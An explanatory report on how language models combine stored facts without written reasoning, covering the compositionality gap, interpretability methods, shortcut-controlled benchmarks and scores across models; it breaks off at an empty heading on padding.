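# Latent multi-hop composition in language models and its out-of-distribution failure

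## Stored facts, hops and answering without written reasoning

Latent multi-hop composition is the combining of two or more stored facts inside a language model, with no intermediate step in its written output. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, come to store a great many facts. A capable model will complete "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon, and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono. Those two facts are enough to answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Yet models that recite both facts of such a pair correctly still fail on many of the combined questions when they must answer at once. Researchers call the share of these failures the compositionality gap. The failure is most complete for facts that a network learned separately and that did not appear together in training.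 Explaining it requires some terms for facts and a rough description of the transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models.

### Facts as triples, questions as chains

The literature writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The song example comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, who write its two facts as (Imagine, Performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, Spouse, Yoko Ono). A single triple is an atomic fact, and the step from its subject through its relation to its object is one hop. Two triples chain when the object of one is the subject of the other. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, state the rule for two hops:

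For all entities h, b, t and all relations r₁, r₂: (h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) together imply (h, r₁, r₂, t).

h is the head entity, where the question starts (Imagine), b is the bridge entity (John Lennon), and t is the tail entity, the answer (Yoko Ono). The right-hand side is a composed fact, which Wang and colleagues call an inferred fact. The bridge is the difficult part because the question never names it.

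Longer chains work the same way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, treat each relation as a function that takes one entity and returns another, so the running example becomes spouse(performer(Imagine)) = Yoko Ono. This notation assumes that a relation has only one answer for each entity, but real relations often have several. Lennon married twice, so even this example depends on a convention about which marriage counts.

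The rule determines the right answer but not how a network reaches it. A network might recall Lennon and then look up his wife. It might instead take a shortcut, skipping Lennon and using a direct association between the song and Yoko Ono learned from text that mentions both. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) tests for the first route through one of its consequences. If a model performs the second hop, then recalling Stevie Wonder more strongly while processing "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" should bring its completion closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

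### One forward pass, in order

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of "Colosseum", which the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a fixed stack of layers then refines that vector step by step. The vector at one token position after one layer is the hidden state there. Each layer has two blocks. Attention lets a position read the hidden states of earlier positions as well as its own, but never those of later ones. The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to what is already there, so that the hidden state at position i after layer l is

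h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l),

with a for the attention output and m for the MLP output. After the last layer a final step, the unembedding, converts the state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next piece of text comes from those scores. One sweep from the first layer to the last is a forward pass, and it yields one new token.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual account, in which attention mainly moves information between positions and MLP blocks often recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that this depends on the model family. The study added noise to the subject's name in 17 models, then restored internal activations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. Early MLP layers mattered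 most in GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention layers mattered most in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen. In both cases, recall happens at particular depths in the stack, which matters more for two-hop questions than the type of block involved.

In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the song comes after the word "performer". Attention cannot look ahead, so the model can look up the performer no earlier than the last token of "Imagine". Some block there has to add John Lennon to the hidden state. Attention in a later layer can carry that information to the final position, where a later block can retrieve the spouse. The second lookup needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer. If the first finishes in layer 10, nothing stored only in layers 1 to 9 can help with the second. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*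 (2025) reports that, for questions of up to four hops, shallower layers handle the earlier hops and deeper layers handle the later ones.

A network can therefore store a fact and still be unable to use it. The prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is" contains the name, so a copy of the fact in layer 5 is enough. In the combined question, the network identifies Lennon only after layer 10, too late to use the copy in layer 5. A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer and runs through the layers once, in order, so it also needs the spouse fact in its upper layers, but training may not put a copy there.

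Some questions that need two facts, such as which of two people is older, don't require sequential lookups. Neither birth date depends on the other, so the same layers can retrieve both at once. When the lookups must happen in sequence, a simple shortage of layers doesn't seem the likely reason that models fail. The models that Biran and colleagues studied have between 32 and 80 layers, which looks like enough for two lookups if each fact is stored at a useful depth.

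Writing the bridge down removes the constraint. Suppose the model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon." Each new token joins the input, and the network runs again from its first layer. When the model then has to name the spouse, "John Lennon" is already in the input, so the early layers can look him up. Researchers call such written intermediate steps chain-of-thought (CoT), and they use "no-CoT" for tests in which the model must answer at once. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, call the two modes explicit and implicit reasoning, and describe the written steps as extending a model's computation beyond its layers.

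Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, note that chain-of-thought is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones in a standard transformer. They also bound the serial computation a model can do between one readable token and the next by counting the longest chain of elementary operations in the network. At maximum input length, the count is at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. These bounds cover serial computation of any kind. They don't measure how many facts a model can chain, because one lookup uses many operations and the count ignores whether the right fact is stored at the right depth.

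### Reading and swapping hidden states

Researchers often use two tools to find where a network represents an entity such as John Lennon. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding step that normally follows the last layer to a hidden state from a middle layer, producing a ranked list of tokens. If "Lennon" tops the list at the position of "Imagine" in layer 12, the state there holds information that points to Lennon. Later layers may not use that information, which is why Barez and colleagues call the method "correlational rather than causal". Lennon's absence from the top of the list is also weak evidence that the information is missing. The lens assumes that middle layers encode things in the same format as the final layer, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* attributes its uninterpretable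 output in early layers to this assumption. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) likewise treats its early-layer rankings as hard to trust, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a systematic bias toward some vocabulary items until the very end of the network. Biran and colleagues found bridge entities in early layers where the lens did not rank them near the top. They used the second tool, Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into another prompt designed to make the model describe it in words.

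Even with a good readout method, the order in which entities become readable can mislead about how a network reached its answer. Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to questions of two to four hops. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the subject (layer 5.6). They saw no such inversion on two-hop questions. The argument from layer order still holds, because it concerns answers that a network actually computes from the bridge.

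Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The experimenter runs the model on a second prompt, saves a hidden state, puts it in place of the matching state in the first run, and lets the remaining layers finish. Suppose the first prompt is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and the second is "The spouse of the performer of Born to Run is", whose answer is Patti Scialfa, the wife of Bruce Springsteen. If copying the state at the end of the song title from the second run into the first changes the answer from Yoko Ono to Patti Scialfa, the answer depends on something in that state. Wang and colleagues measure the fraction of examples in which a swap changes the model's top prediction.

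The "something" is still unidentified, since the state might hold the performer or only the song. Patching picks up only the difference between the two prompts, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns, and its results hold only for prompts of the kind tested. The direction of the swap also matters. Putting a corrupted state into a good run tests whether the original state was necessary, while putting a good state into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient, and neither result implies the other. If the corrupted prompt is "The birthplace of the performer of Born to Run is", restoring the bridge gives at best Liverpool, Lennon's birthplace, and never Yoko Ono, because the answer depends on both the bridge and the second relation. Failing to get Yoko Ono therefore doesn't show that the bridge has no effect.

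Redundancy can cause the opposite error, because a direct association between song and spouse could keep the answer intact after a patch has removed the bridge. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup components that take over when the main ones fail. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of corruption method and metric can change the interpretation. Patching is still stronger evidence than the lens. Wang and colleagues use the lens to identify what a state holds and patching to measure whether the answer depends on it.

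### Facts learned but never combined

Research on two-hop questions uses "out-of-distribution" more narrowly than most of machine learning, where it means inputs unlike those in the training set. The central result would seem trivial under the usual meaning. Wang and colleagues build an artificial world from a random graph with 200 relations, in which each entity is the subject of 20 facts. Their main experiments use 2,000 entities, which gives 40,000 atomic facts. They label a random 95 per cent of these in-distribution (ID) and the other 5 per cent (2,000 facts) out-of-distribution (OOD). The network trains on all 40,000 atomic facts. The only composed facts it trains on are a portion of those that chain two ID facts. The ID test consists of held-out chains of ID facts, and the OOD test consists of chains of OOD facts.

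In both tests, the composed question is new to the network, but the facts it combines are familiar. Wang and colleagues' network reproduces its training set, including the OOD atomic facts, with over 99 per cent accuracy. OOD facts differ from the others only in that they never appear as links in a chain during training. Suppose a training text states that Lennon performed "Imagine" and that he married Ono, and also contains thousands of sentences about the spouses of other songs' performers, none of which draws on either Lennon fact. Both Lennon facts are then OOD. A question can also combine a fact that was used in chains during training with one that was not, in either order, which gives four types of test question.

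The split is clean only because the experimenters control the training data. For a model trained on a large part of the web, nobody has a full list of which facts appeared in chained sentences, so evidence from such models about OOD composition is mostly indirect.

The composition rule holds for all entities and all relations. A network that has learned it in that general form has a reusable procedure that can chain any two facts it stores, including two it learned separately and has never had to connect. A network that chains only facts it has practised chaining has something closer to a collection of local lookups, however well it scores on ID questions. The difference affects both storage and updates. In Wang and colleagues' artificial world, each entity has 20 atomic facts but heads 400 two-hop chains, so a network that stored every composed fact separately would need room for 800,000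 composed facts in addition to the 40,000 atomic ones. If one atomic fact changes, a network with the procedure has little to correct, whereas every separately stored fact that depends on it becomes out of date.

A model can usually write down the bridge entity when it answers a question. But Wang and colleagues point out that written reasoning steps are not available during large-scale pretraining, when a model acquires its core abilities, so it must form any connections among its facts at that stage without writing out the steps.

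## The compositionality gap

Some failures on two-hop questions are plain ignorance: a model that doesn't know who performed "Imagine" can't name the performer's wife. The compositionality gap leaves those cases out. A tester takes a set of two-hop questions, asks the model each hop separately, and keeps only the questions where it gets both hops right. The gap is the share of the remaining questions whose composed version the model gets wrong:

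gap = 1 − P(composed answer correct | first hop correct and second hop correct).

If the model answers both hops correctly for N questions, and answers the composed question correctly for M of those N, the gap is (N − M)/N. A missing fact lowers N but does not by itself widen the gap.

In this report, the compositionality gap is the conditional failure rate, meaning the share of composed questions a model gets wrong among those where it gets both hops right. Other papers use the term loosely. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right on each hop, but both hops right for only 80. If it then answers 70 of those 80 composed questions correctly and no others, accuracy drops by 20 points, while the conditional failure rate is 10/80, or 12.5 per cent. *Implicit Reasoning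 in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) uses the term for a network that combines in-distribution facts correctly but fails on out-of-distribution ones.

### Twenty questions, three models

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 two-hop questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the bridge is Simba and the answer is Scar. Three small models answered each hop separately and then the composed question in two phrasings.

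| Model | First hop | Second hop | Composed, phrasing 1 | Composed, phrasing 2 | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20/20 | 20/20 | 12/20 | 14/20 | 12/20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19/20 | 20/20 | 12/20 | 11/20 | 10/20 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20/20 | 20/20 | 11/20 | 11/20 | 9/20 |

Qwen3-1.7B answers both hops correctly for all 20 questions, so its gap is 40 per cent (8/20) in the first phrasing and 30 per cent (6/20) in the second. The model stores the same facts in both cases, but two questions went from wrong to right when Yavuz reworded them.

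Gemma's gap looks steadier, at 45 per cent in both phrasings, but it fails on partly different questions in each. It answered 9 composed questions correctly in both phrasings and 13 in at least one. Requiring a correct answer in both phrasings gives a gap of 55 per cent, and accepting a correct answer in either gives 35 per cent. The table doesn't contain enough information to determine Llama's gap in phrasing 1. Llama missed one first hop, and if it still answered that composed question correctly, the question has to be removed from both N and M, which makes the gap 8/19 (42 per cent) instead of 7/19 (37 per cent).

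These figures are imprecise because the test has so few questions. For 8 failures out of 20, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval is about 19 to 64 per cent, so the test can't rank the three models. It does show that all three answer nearly every single-hop question correctly but fail on a large minority of the combined questions.

### Does the gap shrink as models grow?

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. One of their question sets, Compositional Celebrities, has 8,693 questions of 17 types. Each question links a person to a country or a year, and then to something else, such as the country's capital or the US president in that year. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching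 Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, put the failure rate Press and colleagues observed at about 40 per cent. The paper became influential for finding that, in Wang and colleagues' summary, the gap does not decrease as models get larger. This suggested that larger models were storing more facts without getting better at combining them. In October 2026 Venuto and Venuto still cited the result as evidence that scale alone doesn't solve the problem.

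Later measurements give a less flat picture. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested newer models on four tasks with 100 examples each:

- from an English word to its antonym to the Spanish for that antonym;
- from a number to that number plus 100 to twice the result;
- from a park to its country to the country's capital;
- from a book to its author to the author's birth year.

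Each prompt contained ten input-output examples followed by the test input. The condition for including a test case was stricter than usual. If there was a second route to the answer, such as translating a word before finding its antonym, the model also had to get the hops of that route right.

The gap fell with size in both model families that Khandelwal and Pavlick tracked. In Meta's Llama 3 it went from 72 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 39 per cent at 405 billion, and in OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, from 74 per cent at 1 billion to 49 per cent at 32 billion. The improvement levelled off, with none between the 70-billion and the instruction-tuned 405-billion Llama models. They also compared models that write out long reasoning before answering with other models of the same generation. The gap was 41 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 31 per cent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.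 It was 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 18 per cent for the reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI has not published how o4-mini works, and Khandelwal and Pavlick decline to guess at the cause of the larger drop. The two reasoning models could write down the bridge, so their scores are not evidence about latent composition.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Press and colleagues used older models and full written questions, while Khandelwal and Pavlick used bare pairs, half of them in tasks that don't involve facts about the world. The gap also stopped shrinking after it fell from 72 to 39 per cent, so scale has not closed it, at least in models from 2025 and earlier.

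The definition also makes it hard to compare models of different sizes. A larger model knows more single hops, so more questions enter N, and the new ones probably involve more obscure facts. Suppose a small model has both hops for 100 questions and composes 40 of them. A larger one composes 60 of the same 100, but it also has both hops for another 100 harder questions and composes 20 of those. The larger model does better on the shared questions, yet both models have a gap of 60 per cent. To avoid this, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, compared models only on questions for which all of them had both hops. On such matched sets, GPT-4o composed 6.7 percentage points more than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro composed 2.4 points more than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the gain from scale was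 modest. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, compared accuracy with and without written reasoning on real-world questions, and also thought the difference might be narrowing as models grow.

### What counts as knowing a hop

The condition "both hops correct" usually rests on one right answer to one wording of each hop. Suppose a model recalls any given fact in nine wordings out of ten and always chains facts correctly when it recalls them. After it passes both single-hop checks, the composed question requires it to recall both facts again in new wording, which it will do 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time. The tester would report a gap of 19 per cent even though the model has no trouble composing facts.

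Yu and colleagues measured how much unstable recall contributes to the failures. They asked for each fact in several paraphrases and kept a question only if the model answered all of them consistently and also got each sub-question right on its own. The paraphrase check removed 15 to 44 per cent of the questions that passed the sub-question check. Without it, the measured failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points too high, depending on the model. Unstable recall therefore accounts for a minor part of the failures. Their questions are about things like the order of historical events and, unlike the two-hop questions discussed so far, have no bridge. The prompts also allowed the model one to four sentences of reasoning.

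Models that seemed equally knowledgeable failed at very different rates on the questions left after both checks. Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes 3, a model trained on examples of written reasoning, answered 87.7 and 88.0 per cent of the paraphrased fact questions correctly. On the remaining questions that compare two events, Qwen3-8B failed on none and DeepHermes 3 on 47 per cent. There were only 17 and 19 such questions for the two models, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance.

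A strict check can also mistake other problems for ignorance. By Yu and colleagues' test, the base version of Llama-3-8B, before any training to follow instructions, had stable knowledge of 0.0 per cent of facts like the year the telephone was invented. They conclude that base models lack the knowledge, but it seems more likely that a base model can't handle a prompt that uses a chat format and requires an answer inside particular tags. Format and scoring also distorted the later results. Of the 251 failures they reviewed that had passed both checks, 70 were artefacts of format or scoring, with reasoning that was substantially correct.

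### Wording and the mix of relations

One model's gap differed by ten points between Yavuz's two phrasings. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's experiments, the layout of the prompt made no significant difference for Llama 3 3B, but the content did. Their standard prompts never name the relations. The model is given ten parks paired with ten capitals and has to work out that the task is "capital of the country this park is in". When they added a short instruction at the start, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap fell faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model came much nearer to closing it. So some of the failures without instructions were probably failures to identify the task rather than to compose.

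The choice of relations matters far more than that. Across Khandelwal and Pavlick's 18 tasks, the gap for Llama 3 3B ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. How often the model got all the hops in a task right did not predict how often it then solved the composition (r² = 0.00). An average gap across tasks therefore depends mostly on which tasks are included.

The compositionality gap depends heavily on the mix of question types in a dataset, as results from Yang and colleagues show. They measured latent composability, which is one minus the gap, after excluding questions that a model could guess. GPT-4o scored 84.5 per cent when the bridge was a country (the national anthem of someone's country of birth) and 5.7 per cent when it was a year (the Nobel laureate in literature for someone's year of birth). About 96 per cent of the questions in their set have a year as the bridge, so its overall score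 was 7.6 per cent, a gap of more than 92 per cent. In Compositional Celebrities, the bridge is a country in about three quarters of the questions. Weighting GPT-4o's two rates by that mix gives 0.754 × 84.5 + 0.246 × 5.7, or about 65 per cent, and hence a gap of about 35 per cent. This estimate is rough, since it assumes that country questions are equally hard in the two sets and that the model knows both hops equally often for each type.

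### Answering with the bridge

Li and colleagues sorted the errors that LLaMA-2-7B made on 200 two-hop examples from MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions for testing edits to a model's facts. The most common error, at 36 per cent, was answering with the bridge entity. For example, the model completed "The head of state of the country where ORLAN holds citizenship is" with "France" instead of Emmanuel Macron. In another 14 per cent, it gave an answer close to the bridge, such as Los Angeles or New York as the capital of the country where the song "Work from Home" originated. In 15 per cent, the answer was of the right type but had no apparent connection to the bridge, such as the United Kingdom or Italy as the nationality of the singer of "I Feel Love", who was the American Donna Summer.

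The first two types suggest that the model identified the right country but failed to apply the second relation. In the third type, the first hop itself may have gone wrong. Two models with the same gap could therefore be failing at different points and need different repairs.

Yavuz reports that the bridge error is typical of all three small models, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where Hamlet is set. The error also appears after researchers change a model's facts. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to treat the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya as a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country of citizenship, it answered "Latvia".

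Yavuz also found that changing a few neurons can make a model answer with the bridge instead of the correct answer. On questions that a model had composed correctly, he used activation patching to set 12 selected neurons to the values they take when the model answers the first hop alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Qwen3-1.7B then began its answer with the bridge in 9 of 11 cases, for example with Simba instead of Scar. The other two models did so in 9 of 11 and 8 of 10 cases, and patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. The 12 selected neurons do not necessarily encode the bridge itself, because copying their values from an unrelated composed question also weakened the correct answer.

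Yang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models sometimes wrote the bridge before the correct answer, even when told to answer directly. Asked for the national anthem of the country where a certain college is based, one model replied that the correct answer was India, and that the anthem of India was Jana Gana Mana. A scorer that looks for the right string anywhere in the output would count this as a success. Yang and colleagues excluded such cases because the model had written out the intermediate step.

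### Right answers without the bridge

Correct answers are also open to doubt, because they lower the gap whether or not the model used the bridge entity. One of Yavuz's 20 questions asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. All three models got it right, perhaps by a shortcut from the tower to Paris. Shortcuts also produce wrong answers. In an example from Li and colleagues, the model was asked for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer. It answered "Italy", apparently from his nationality, but the data set's answer is England, as the home of football.

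When a model reaches the right answer through a shortcut, the compositionality gap understates how often composition fails. This can affect most of the questions in Compositional Celebrities. Yang and colleagues searched a large public training corpus and found that, for 85 per cent of the questions, the person and the answer appear together in at least one document.

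## Telling real composition from shortcuts

When a document mentions both the subject of a question and its answer, a model can learn to connect the two without the bridge. This is a serious problem for the running example because text about "Imagine" often mentions Yoko Ono. She and Lennon made the film that accompanied the album *Imagine*, and in 2017 the US National Music Publishers' Association announced that she would share the credit for writing the song. The answer "Yoko Ono" is therefore weak evidence that a model went through Lennon.

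A good test of composition has to avoid both spurious successes, where a model answers correctly without combining the two facts, and spurious failures, where a model that can combine them is marked wrong. This is difficult because strict measures against spurious successes also exclude some answers that the model did reach by combining the facts.

### How an answer can be right or wrong for the wrong reason

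Yang and colleagues classify shortcuts by which part of the question the model can ignore. The link between "Imagine" and Ono is a subject-object shortcut, in which the model goes from the head to the answer and ignores the relations. In a relation-object shortcut, the model ignores the head instead. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, so a model that ignores Johansson can answer correctly by naming the most likely host (she was born in 1984, the year of the Los Angeles Games). The running example may have this flaw too, since a model asked only to name a rock star's wife could easily answer Yoko Ono.

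A description of the bridge entity can also be so familiar that it works as a name. Writers call Andrew Johnson "the 17th US president" so often that a network's early layers can probably recognise the phrase much as they recognise "Andrew Johnson". A nominally two-hop question about the 17th president's birthday then takes the network closer to one hop. In other questions, the head entity's name reveals the bridge. For example, the name "University of Washington" is enough to guess that the university is in the United States, without recalling a fact about it.

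A model that can compose facts may still fail a multi-hop question. For example, Lennon's first wife was Cynthia Powell, so a model that answered "Cynthia" might have made both hops correctly and still been marked wrong. Missing facts and trouble with the prompt's format can also cause spurious failures.

Balesni and colleagues rule out shortcuts by training models on invented facts, which no other text could have connected. That method measures how well a model combines newly learned facts. To test how well a model combines facts from its original training, the tester has to find real questions that the model can't answer with a shortcut.

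### Removing facts that appeared together

Yang and colleagues built such a set, called SOCRATES, by generating many questions and discarding most of them. They took their facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and looked for hops that are well known separately but that people have little reason to combine in writing, such as an actor's year of birth and that year's Nobel laureate in literature. They avoided chains that go from a novel to its main character to the character's creator, because the creator is the novel's author. They dropped questions whose answer can also be reached by another popular route, which removes the Johansson question because she was also born in the United States. They also dropped heads whose names reveal the bridge, relations such as "child of" that often have several answers, and any single hop with more than one correct answer. Lennon's two marriages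 would be enough to exclude "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?"

They then turned the surviving pairs of facts into text, choosing the wording of each question at random, which gave about 100,000 test cases. Each is an unfinished sentence, so a base model that hasn't been trained to answer questions can complete it.

The researchers next applied a co-occurrence filter. They rejected a test case if any name of the head and any name of the answer appeared in the same document, even if the mentions were unrelated, anywhere in a collection of about 4.8 billion documents. Only 7,232 cases, about 7 per cent, survived. The collection combines six public training corpora and stands in for the data that companies do not publish. Because it can miss documents that a particular model saw, the researchers repeated the check across the web with Google Search, and the strong results on some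 types of question held up.

The remaining checks depend on the model. As with the gap, a case counted only if the model answered both single-hop questions correctly. To detect guessing, the researchers gave the model two stripped-down versions of the combined question. One replaced Johansson's name with "the person", and the other left out the birth entirely. They removed a case if the model answered both the full question and a stripped version correctly. They also removed correct answers in which the model had written the bridge or listed several candidates. Latent composability is the share of the remaining cases that the model answered correctly.

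The guessing check removes only questions that the model got right, so it can understate how often the model combines the facts. Suppose a model knows both hops for 100 questions, answers 30 of the combined questions correctly, and still answers 10 of those 30 correctly when the head is missing. The check removes those 10, leaving a score of 20/90, or 22 per cent. If the model guessed all ten, it combined the facts in 20 per cent of the original 100 cases. If it combined the facts in all ten, the figure is 30 per cent. The score is therefore near the low end of the possible range, which is the safer direction for error in a test meant to show that composition happens at all.

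### What survives the filter

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored highest of the 41 models on this set, with latent composability of 8.4 and 7.6 per cent. GPT-4o reached 92.8 per cent on the same kind of question when it could write out its reasoning, and models almost never answered a question correctly without written steps but incorrectly with them. The questions are therefore answerable, and the models have the facts in a usable form.

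Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 82.6 per cent on country questions and 6.7 per cent on year questions, almost the same split as GPT-4o. The overall score is low because most of the questions are year questions. Documents about a person tend to mention things connected with that person's country, so the filter removed most of the country questions. Of the 7,232 questions that remained, 166 have a country as the bridge and 6,975 have a year.

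The country result rests on at most 166 questions, but a score above 80 per cent is very hard to explain by association when the head and answer of each question never appear together in any of 4.8 billion documents. Models from 2024 could combine facts silently, at least through countries. The year result is low but not zero. GPT-4o answered 438 combined questions correctly. At most 140 of these had a country as the bridge (84.5 per cent of 166), and at most 91 had a city or a university, since the set has only 91 such questions. More than 200 must therefore have had a year as the bridge.

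Some of those were probably lucky guesses. The set has 1,389 questions about the city that hosted some event in a person's birth year, including some about the Winter Olympics. A model with only a rough idea of when the person was born could narrow the Olympics questions to two or three plausible Games and would often guess right. The guessing check misses this because its stripped-down questions give no hint of the period.

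The reason countries work so much better is unsettled. Yang and colleagues speculate that training text more often presents facts about countries together, or already combined. They also examined Mistral 7B with Patchscopes and found the bridge in its hidden states more often for country questions than for year questions. This is consistent with a failure at the first hop, where the model doesn't fully resolve the year, but it doesn't rule out a second problem at a later step.

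To measure how much the filtering matters, they built a comparison set with nearly the same mix of relations but no protection against shortcuts, and dropped the guessing checks from the scoring. Averaged over models, composability was about three times as high. In the Compositional Celebrities set that Press and colleagues used, exposure to shortcuts varies greatly with the type of question. The celebrity and the answer appear in the same document for all 468 questions that ask for a national capital, but for only 96 of the 468 that ask for a country's name in Urdu.

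OLMo 7B allowed a cleaner check because the Allen Institute for AI published its entire training text. Yang and colleagues could therefore confirm that the heads and answers never appeared together in any training sequence. They examined 557 versions of the model saved during training. For 110 questions, OLMo got both hops right at some point and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of the 110 combined questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of those 13 it learned the single hops before the combination. The success rate is low, but these 13 cases are about as close to proof of latent composition as evidence from outputs can get.

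### Greenblatt's chains of unrelated facts

In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt built questions from unrelated facts instead of searching for pairs of entities that had never appeared in the same document. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

Every chain starts from a question whose answer is a whole number: the atomic number of an element, the age at which a famous person died, the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives or in its own legislature, or an item of trivia such as the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. That number can then identify an element by atomic number, a state by order of joining the union, or, when added to 1900, the year of a Nobel Prize, an Academy Award or a Miss America title. A further hop can lead from a state to its motto, flower or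 number of counties, or from a prizewinner to a year or day of birth. If the result is another number, the chain can continue. No type of step appears twice in one question, which rules out circular questions about the atomic number of an element with a given atomic number.

A two-hop question might ask who won the literature prize in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A three-hop question asks for the flower of the Nth state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. A four-hop question asks which element's atomic number equals the day of the month on which a literature laureate was born, where the atomic number of magnesium determines the year of the laureate's prize.

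Greenblatt chose templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5 per cent of the time, and he applied the same standard to the intermediate values. He left out bridge descriptions that work as names, like "the 17th US president". To avoid spurious failures, he used only years in which a Nobel Prize had a single winner, and never asked for the birthdays of Miss America winners, which models do not reliably remember. To guard against memorized combinations, he relied on the oddness of the questions rather than a search of training text. A document that connects rubidium with a novelist's prize seems unlikely, but this is a judgement about plausibility, whereas Yang and colleagues have a count.

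The models had to answer immediately, and a response with any other text before the answer counted as wrong. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for the plain question and then for the question followed by the numbers from 1 to 300 as padding (discussed below).

| Model | Two hops, plain | Two hops, padded | Three hops, plain | Three hops, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
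| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, in its best setting, scored 9.7 per cent on two-hop questions and 3.9 per cent on three-hop questions. Its three-hop score is no better than guessing, and Opus 4's 7 per cent is only slightly above chance. On four-hop questions, every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance. Opus 4.5, although newer, did worse than Opus 4.

Most of the two-hop questions have a number as their intermediate answer, like the year questions that GPT-4o almost always failed. Gemini 3 Pro's 60 per cent is therefore an advance on the hard type of question, and the earlier finding that models compose well only through countries does not apply to it. Familiarity still matters, since Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 per cent on a subset built from facts that Greenblatt considered more prominent. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60 to 53 per cent on that subset, and Greenblatt's tentative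 explanation is that it is unusually good at remembering award winners, which the subset leaves out.

These scores are raw accuracy, whereas the compositionality gap counts only questions for which a model knows both hops. Greenblatt tested the single hops only on Opus 4.5, which got 99.7 per cent of them right. It also got 96.8 per cent of the full questions right when it could reason in writing, so the questions are fair and the dataset's answers are sound. Because Opus 4.5 knows nearly every fact and scored below Opus 4's 31 per cent, its gap on two-hop questions must be about 69 per cent or more. The gap is unknown for the other models. If Gemini 3 Pro recalls each fact 95 per cent of the time, it knows both hops for about 90 per cent of the two-hop questions, and its 60 per cent accuracy rises to about two thirds on those questions. GPT-4 probably lacks more of the facts, which may explain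 some of its failures.

The Gemini scores may also be unreliable, as Greenblatt himself noted, because Google offers no way to switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. To discourage it, he wrote the start of the model's reply himself, using OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. He also put 20 solved examples in every prompt, which made the model reason much less often, and he marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it. This unusual set-up could lower the scores. It could also inflate them if the model sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter failed to return the text. Greenblatt put the chance of a significant overestimate at a bit less than 10 per cent. He had capped responses at 20 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden steps, and raising the cap did not change the scores much. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions also counts against hidden reasoning,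 because written steps would have solved most of them.

### Padding and repetition

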